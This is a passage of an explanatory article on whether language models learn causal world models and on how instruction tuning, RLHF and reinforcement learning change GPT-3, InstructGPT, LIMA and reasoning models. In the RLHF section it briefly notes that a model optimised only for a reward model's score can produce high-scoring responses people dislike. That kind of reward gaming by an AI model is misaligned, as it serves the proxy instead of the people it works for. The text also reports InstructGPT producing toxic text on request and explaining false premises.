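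In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler representation of the board. The network represented discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, and adding one set of numbers to its activity was enough to flip a disc. But late in the game, it often computed the legal moves before the full board. It may have used shortcuts, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move when the board is nearly full. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

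These results refute the claim that a model trained on sequences of symbols can learn only surface statistics. They are weaker evidence about learning causes from ordinary text. In Othello, the moves fully determine the board and every move is in the transcript, so there are no hidden common causes to mislead the model, whereas news stories leave out most of what caused the events they describe. The amount of data also mattered. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

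### What successful adaptation implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approached the question from the opposite direction. They asked what must be true of an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes, however it was trained. They measured its performance by regret, written δ, which is the difference between the average reward of the best possible policy and that of the agent. Their theorem has these conditions:

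- The agent's decision affects its reward directly and does not change the environment variables on which the reward depends. Predicting a label fits this condition, but steering a robot does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single policy is always optimal.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant.
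- The description of the environment includes all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.

Under these conditions, an observer who knows the agent's policy for every such change can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. This works for almost all environments, with exceptions only for finely tuned probabilities. The error in each reconstructed probability is bounded by

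|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where P is the true probability, P′ is the reconstructed one, and γ(δ) is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to δ when regret is small.

The example with A and B illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent that sees neither variable earns a point for correctly guessing whether B is present. An experimenter adds A with probability p, which the agent knows, and otherwise removes B. If A causes B, the chance that B is present is 0.8p, so the agent should guess "present" when p exceeds 0.625. If B causes A, the chance is only 0.5p, and "present" is never the better guess. We can therefore infer the direction of the arrow from the point at which an optimal agent switches its guess. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole graph and its probabilities.

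The theorem shows that adapting this broadly requires a causal model, not that predicting text produces one. GPT-3 was far from adapting this broadly, since its answers could change with the order of the options. Richens and Everitt also stated that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not identify one, which agrees with the sceptics' argument. "Learning a causal model" here means only that the agent's decisions across all these changes contain the same information as the model. The network need not contain a recognisable graph.

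*General agents contain world models* (2025) proved a related result for agents that pursue goals. But an agent that considers only the immediate outcome of each action can be optimal without learning how its environment changes from one state to the next. How much causal knowledge a system needs therefore depends on the task, and it may need very little to score well on a narrow one.

### How reliable is prediction alone?

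Binz and Schulz were not surprised that GPT-3 failed their wine-cask task, because they thought learning about interventions from passive data was "hard to impossible". They recommended letting models interact with the world. But their prompt stated which substance caused which, so GPT-3 did not have to infer the direction of causation from data. It needed the general rule that adding an effect by hand does not bring about its cause, and textbooks explain that rule in words. The failure is evidence that the GPT-3 model they tested could not apply the rule in that task, not that prediction could never teach it.

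No learner can tell apart causal structures that fit its data equally well unless it makes further assumptions. This limit applies equally to a human scientist with the same records, and it is the only defensible sense in which a model cannot learn cause and effect by predicting text. It does not prevent a language model from learning causal facts that people have written down, or general methods for finding new ones. Current models recover stated causal graphs almost perfectly, but their developers also train them with feedback and on problems with checkable answers, so their success does not show what prediction alone can do.

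There is better evidence that prediction is an unreliable way to learn cause and effect. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) studied transformers in an artificial world where the true causes of each token were known. Ordinary next-token training did not teach them to base their predictions only on the causally relevant earlier tokens, even when the training text put causes before effects. More data and larger models did not remove the problem. Transformers trained with a modified method could handle situations outside their training data that ordinarily trained ones could not, and the method brought similar gains in a small test of natural-language question answering.

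Reliance on irrelevant tokens resembles GPT-3's errors with the counterfactual sentences about pets. Such tokens often help predict the next word in ordinary text, so a model can lower its loss by using them. This reliance causes errors when a question separates a token from the cause it usually accompanies.

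## How was GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and what improved?

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* showed how GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". GPT-3 continued with more requests for explanations, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old". This is a reasonable continuation for a base model, because such a sentence on a web page could easily belong to a list of exercises. A version of GPT-3 with further training answered the request, writing "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and adding that they sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see.

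OpenAI called the new models InstructGPT. Jan Leike, who headed its alignment research, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing what a user wants. A few-shot prompt can narrow this gap by making the answer the likely continuation, but the user has to write a new prompt for each task. In 2021 two other research groups had tried to remove that step by training on existing datasets, a simpler method than OpenAI's.

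### Turning datasets into instructions

Instruction tuning continues a language model's training on written instructions paired with good responses. Researchers already had labelled datasets for many tasks, and templates can turn these into instructions. For example, the pair "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." becomes a request to translate the English sentence into French, with the French sentence as the response. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) converted 62 public datasets this way. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. For questions with a fixed set of answers, they listed the options.

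The researchers trained LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on this mixture and called the result FLAN. To test whether it could follow instructions for unfamiliar kinds of task, they sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type and left each cluster out of training before testing on it. When they tested inference, judging whether one statement follows from another, they also left out paraphrasing because the two are similar. FLAN is therefore a set of models, each trained with different kinds of task left out.

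FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10, using the template that worked best on a separate set of questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on some of the datasets. Its figures for FLAN are averages over templates, and neither FLAN nor its base model had solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Base model | FLAN | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
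| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.6 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 21.9 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| ANLI R3 (inference) | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| HellaSwag (ending to a story or instructions) | 57.0 | 56.4 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

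FLAN improved most on tasks that people would naturally phrase as an instruction or question. It gained little or nothing on most tests that amount to finishing a text, which a base model already does, and it beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronouns. Its score on COPA, the only test in the table specifically about causes, hardly changed.

Comparing FLAN with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because GPT-3 and FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, had different training data. LaMDA-PT's training data came from a collection of 2.49 trillion tokens that included web pages with computer code. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is better, but it may overstate the gain because LaMDA-PT was given prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3. Putting examples in the prompt also achieved much of the gain on general knowledge without any tuning. On another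 version of TriviaQA, ten examples raised LaMDA-PT's score from 18.4% to 55.1%, while FLAN scored 55.0% with none.

### Number of tasks, wording and model size

Wei and colleagues then set aside three clusters for testing and trained on the others, adding them one at a time, up to seven. Average performance on the test clusters rose with almost every addition and had not levelled off at seven. Only the sentiment cluster contributed almost nothing. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one also helped, but writing more templates for each dataset made very little difference.

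The instructions in FLAN's training examples mattered. The model averaged 55.2 across four types of task with them, but 37.3 when the examples contained only inputs and outputs. Adding the task and dataset names before each input raised this to about 47. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough, and the model also had to learn how the wording of a request relates to the task.

Wei and colleagues tested instruction tuning on models of five sizes. It improved performance on new kinds of task in the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

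Experiments with a different type of model contradicted this result. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained an 11-billion-parameter model called T0 and also saw gains in a 3-billion-parameter version. They suggested two possible explanations. Their base model, T5, had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, which is often more effective pre-training than predicting the next token. Their instructions were also more varied. Thirty-six volunteers from eight countries helped write them, and in one template the administrator of a question-and-answer website asks whether two posts can be merged. The researchers did not test either explanation separately.

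T0's training left out four types of task: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets of these types, although it was 16 times smaller. The two exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag, where FLAN also fell short. The instructions partly caused T0's weak result on HellaSwag, since its typical score rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed them from the prompt.

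Sanh and colleagues found that training with more prompts per dataset usually improved T0's scores and made them less dependent on wording. They also tested davinci with ten prompts on an inference dataset. The prompt OpenAI had used scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Demonstrations from contractors

FLAN and T0 learned mostly from tasks that a program can grade, but OpenAI's customers usually made other kinds of requests. In a sample of their prompts, 46% asked the model to write something, 11% asked for ideas, and only about 18% involved classification or answering questions. Few of these requests have a single right answer, so Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used people's judgements to train InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote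 example responses and ranked the models' own.

At first the contractors also had to write the prompts, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI trained an early version on this material and released it in January 2021. Customers tried it on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. OpenAI removed personal details, used at most 200 prompts from each user, and took the prompts for the final tests from separate customers.

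Training had three stages, with these numbers of prompts.

| Stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the supervised stage, GPT-3 learned to predict the contractors' responses over 16 passes through the data. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting responses it had not seen, but people rated its output more highly with further training, so predicting the exact words of a good response is evidently different from writing one that people like.

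### The reward model

Ranking responses is quicker than writing them, but a person still cannot judge every response that a model produces during training. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' preferences. It takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the reward. For a prompt with K ranked responses, the loss is

loss = −(1 / M) Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

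Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the response the contractor preferred in a pair, y₂ is the other response, and r is the reward. The sum runs over all M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs of the K responses, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference between the two rewards into the predicted probability that the contractor prefers y₁.

If both responses get the same reward, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the pair's loss is 0.69. If the preferred response gets a reward 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it gets a reward 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the reward of the response the contractor preferred relative to the other. Only the difference between the rewards affects the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it so that the contractors' demonstrations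 had an average reward of 0.

OpenAI's researchers kept all the pairs of responses to a prompt together when training the reward model. When they mixed the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT, since training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

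The reward model predicted the preferences of contractors in its training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so the model learned from judgements on which people often disagreed, and it predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

### Reinforcement learning and its penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Here the language model received a customer's prompt and wrote a response, and the reward model scored it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The full procedure, from human comparisons to this step, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training tried to maximise

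objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where E stands for an average, π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning. That starting model had already learned from the demonstrations. The first term, r(x, y), is the reward.

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a language model trained only to maximize its score can produce responses that score well but that people dislike. The penalty grows when the current model makes a response much more likely than the starting model did. With OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02, a 200-token response in which every token has become twice as likely incurs a penalty of about 2.8 points, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the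 reward by more than that. In tests with different values of β, people gave the best ratings to models trained with 0.01 or 0.02. Ratings were poor at 0, which removes the penalty, and at 2.

The last term trains the model on ordinary next-token prediction, where z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI set γ, which controls how much this term counts, to 27.8. It added the term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some standard tests.

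This training took little computation compared with pre-training. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, while training GPT-3 used 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a quadrillion operations per second.

### Which outputs people preferred

Contractors who compared outputs from the 175-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3 preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of following instructions, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). Two of the researchers had competed to find the best prompt for GPT-3, each spending an hour on the search.

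An InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters also outperformed the full GPT-3, judging by how often each beat a third model trained only on demonstrations. On requests from OpenAI's customers, this further training helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using an early InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. They also trained the full GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN data and, separately, from the T0 data. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. All these models started from the same base model, so the difference must come from the later training. Reinforcement learning alone cannot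 explain it, because the data also differed and even the model trained only on demonstrations did better than the FLAN and T0 versions.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022, but it trained the released models by a slightly different method from the one in the paper. Results that outside researchers got from the public service therefore do not apply exactly to the paper's models.

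### Invented facts and common misconceptions

In tasks such as summarising, a response should contain only information from the text the user supplied. InstructGPT added other information in 21% of such cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's figures for all model sizes combined were 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the model trained only on demonstrations, and 17% for InstructGPT. The improvement therefore came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning undid part of it but made the output more popular.

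Two features of the training could explain this. When contractors labelled training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, reversing that order only for the final evaluation. The contractors' demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, and a short response leaves less room for made-up claims.

A model can learn common false beliefs from its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of such beliefs. Many concern causes, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the full GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

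The largest models were generally the least truthful on this test, which fits the idea that a model better at imitating text is also better at imitating popular mistakes. With its most helpful prompt, GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But "no comment" counts as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. These scores do not measure how often GPT-3 was wrong on ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues had tried out the first 437 questions on GPT-3 and kept only those that it did not consistently get right.

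When people judged the answers to TruthfulQA, InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 was significant but small, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues described a larger gain in their introduction, where they wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Automatic scoring showed gains at least that large, but two of TruthfulQA's creators told them that this scoring exaggerated the improvement.

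InstructGPT also followed instructions to be offensive, and its text was then much more toxic than GPT-3's. Its text was less toxic than GPT-3's when it was told to be respectful, and about as toxic when it was given neither instruction.

### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at other tasks, which researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues measured this effect on standard tests. The table compares three models with 175 billion parameters: GPT-3, a model trained with RLHF but without the pre-training text, and InstructGPT, which was trained with both. Each test has its own scale from 0 to 100.

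| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF without pre-training text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading, with counting and comparing) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
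| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF alone lowered every score in the table. Adding the pre-training text restored much of the loss without greatly changing how people rated the output, and InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the scores, and it reduced the reward considerably.

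The fix was least successful on DROP without examples in the prompt, where InstructGPT scored little more than half as much as GPT-3. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, about as badly, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. Some of the loss may come from the scoring method, which measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. This would explain why most of the gap disappeared once the prompt contained examples of short answers.

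### Whose preferences were they?

A small group of paid contractors supplied the preferences that shaped InstructGPT. OpenAI chose people who were good at spotting sensitive content and who tended to agree with its researchers about which responses were better. Of the nineteen who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

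OpenAI's researchers gave the contractors instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, but the contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. For most of the project, OpenAI selected the customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so they were not typical of the public. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had matched GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group and not to human values in general.

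OpenAI checked whether the results were specific to the people who had produced the training data. A second group of contractors, who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But OpenAI had hired this group through the same two companies, so the check is weak evidence of how other kinds of users would have judged the output.

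### Why preference is not a test of reasoning

A model can win a comparison just by attempting the task. If GPT-3 responds to the moon-landing request with more requests, any recognisable explanation will beat it, even a poor one. The 85% figure therefore includes both better answers and cases in which GPT-3 did not answer, and it does not measure how often InstructGPT was right.

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT a simple causal question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin would attract the cannonball because pumpkins are strong magnets, and that the ball would then bounce off. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the weight of the ball, and gave possible outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Most readers would prefer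 InstructGPT's answer, which is closer to the truth but avoids committing to the obvious result. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility. The example makes GPT-3 look less knowledgeable than it was, because its prompt did not show that an answer should follow.

InstructGPT could also give well-written explanations for false claims. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, though it added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers thought this happened because the training data contained too few questions with false premises. A reward model learns about causes only from its pre-training and the contractors' choices, so it can reward wrong explanations if the contractors tend to find them convincing.

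Results were mixed on tests with right answers. With examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT scored 76.5% on an inference test where GPT-3 had scored 61.4%, but it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on a test of pronouns and on DROP. None of these tests isolates causal reasoning. In the closest comparison, Davis and Marcus reran their prompts about everyday situations on text-davinci-002, whose answers were less bizarre than the original GPT-3's but not clearly more accurate.

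## Did instruction tuning add abilities or make existing ones easier to use?

OpenAI's contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Instruction tuning could have caused this by teaching the model new abilities or by making abilities from pre-training easier to use. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a strong version of the second explanation, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which formats to use when it responds to people.

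Researchers can test what the hypothesis implies even though it does not define "capability". If tuning only exposes existing abilities, a small number of examples should be enough, and the base model should do about as well as the tuned model when given a good prompt or when scored on the best of many attempts. If tuning adds abilities, accuracy should keep rising with more training, and the tuned model should solve problems that the base model fails with any prompt.

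### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%.

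LIMA and text-davinci-003 came from different base models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of tuning. LIMA also tended to beat a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples, which is better evidence that a small, careful selection can be enough. But the crowd workers chose the response they preferred and did not score responses against a correct answer.

### Getting the same behaviour from a base model

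Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the effect of tuning token by token. They had Llama-2-chat, a tuned model, answer 1,000 prompts. At every position, they gave the base Llama-2 the same prompt and partial answer and checked how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", or words that begin a refusal.

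These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model received the tuned model's partial answer at every step and because most tokens in any text are easy to predict. A 200-token response would still contain about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one such token near the start can change the rest of the response.

The same researchers also tried to replace tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, gives a base model general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, and its tuned version averaged 4.44. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 also scored slightly higher than its tuned version (4.74 to 4.67), but the 7-billion-parameter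 one scored lower (4.33 to 4.47). Lin and colleagues warned that coding and mathematics might still require tuning.

A base model may answer a request with more requests, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning has to teach a model which response belongs to which request. They found that Llama-2-7B could already match requests with responses before tuning. It gave the real response to a request a higher probability than a response to some other request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than a normally tuned model did. They also trained the base model on LIMA's responses with all the prompts deleted, so this training could not show it which response belonged to which request. A language model acting as judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the normally tuned model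 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons with the normally tuned model.

Training on one narrow task had a similar but smaller effect. After training only on writing poems from their titles, Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests, but training on chess games didn't help. Hewitt and colleagues also got a win rate of 24.4% without any training, by adjusting the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules make the response gradually more likely to end, penalise repetition and change the probabilities of 15 words. They contain no knowledge of recipes or history, so the base model must have supplied the content. The pre-training data might have included instructions with responses, which would make these results less surprising. But training on responses alone worked equally well with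 OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data.

### Style without accuracy

In all three studies, people or language models rated the answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading such ratings can be. The researchers fine-tuned base models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on tests of exam knowledge, factual questions and programming. Using a larger base model improved results, but adding more imitation data did not. When one imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms, it copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list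 and a summary, but the explanation was wrong throughout.

This result weakens the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis more than the hypothesis itself. If raters miss factual errors, LIMA's good ratings are weak evidence of its accuracy. But the hypothesis predicts that a model trained this way will pick up a style and gain no ability. Imitation did raise accuracy when the researchers trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test. Even then, the training might mainly have taught the model to retrieve facts it already had.

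Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy and preference on the same problems. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

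Errors of format stopped falling after about 100 training examples, but errors of reasoning continued to fall through thousands. The same happened with questions that require two facts in sequence, such as "Who is the father of the singer with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023?" Some tasks therefore need more than a thousand examples. This does not prove that the later examples added an ability, because they could have made the model use a weak existing one more reliably.

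Tuning on more kinds of task also keeps improving results. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports experiments in which T5 models were tuned on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised their scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions left out of the tuning, by about the same amount. Only the smallest model stopped improving early. A model that only had to learn one format would not need so many tasks, though it might need them to learn how people phrase different requests.

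### How much information does tuning add?

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts only what a model can gain from changes to its final layer. Such changes were enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but they left a gap in mathematics and factual accuracy. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, objected that knowledge already in a model need not be accessible through its last layer. They proposed measuring how much information someone has to add:

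C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is a task, δ is a target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a program that can use those weights. P may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. C is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ on T. Nobody can compute C exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that reach the target.

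With no added information, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. That is far too little data to teach a system to read and calculate, so most of the ability must have been in the base model.

Post-training (all the training after pre-training) made high scores much easier to reach and raised the best score the researchers could get. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best result on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. This gain suggests an added ability but doesn't prove one, because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, and the base model might score higher with a program nobody has found.

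### Success within k attempts

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, or runs its code against tests, and rewards success. This differs from instruction tuning, but it has revived the same dispute with a more exact measure, pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

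pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Which model looks better can depend on k. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on problem A but lowers it to zero on problem B.

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

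The training seems to have added a great deal when the model gets one attempt, but to have removed an ability and added none when it gets 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems at small k, but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The researchers concluded that the training helps a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, however, could extend the range of problems a model solved.

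A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They checked only about six AIME problems per model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, and argues that the training improves reasoning on this measure.

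Even without guessing, no value of k separates having an ability from lacking it. With enough attempts, random tokens would spell out a correct proof. If training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to 90%, the base model could in principle have found the solution, but no user would have seen it. A user who can't check answers also can't pick the one correct attempt out of 256.

### A few decisive tokens

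If the ability is already in the base model, better sampling might bring it out. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that favours responses whose overall probability under the base model is high, and reports single-attempt accuracy similar to that of reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that this success did not extend to harder problems. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3%, while the sampling method gave no consistent improvement.

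They then ran both models together. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, the program used the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. When the program used the base model's top choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when it used the trained model's choices.

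The small share of changed tokens resembles the result for Llama-2-chat, but here the researchers measured the effect of the changes. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled both response length and accuracy, so a small share of changed tokens is poor evidence that training changed little. Still, the base model wrote the other 96% of the tokens, so it could carry out most of the reasoning once the borrowed tokens steered it in the right direction.

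### When reinforcement learning reaches further

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most base models saw in pre-training, which makes it hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length did not improve pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. But when they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with up to 20. Training on problems far too hard for the base model was much less effective. The studies that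 found no new ability had mostly used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pre-training covers well, so both sets of results can be correct.

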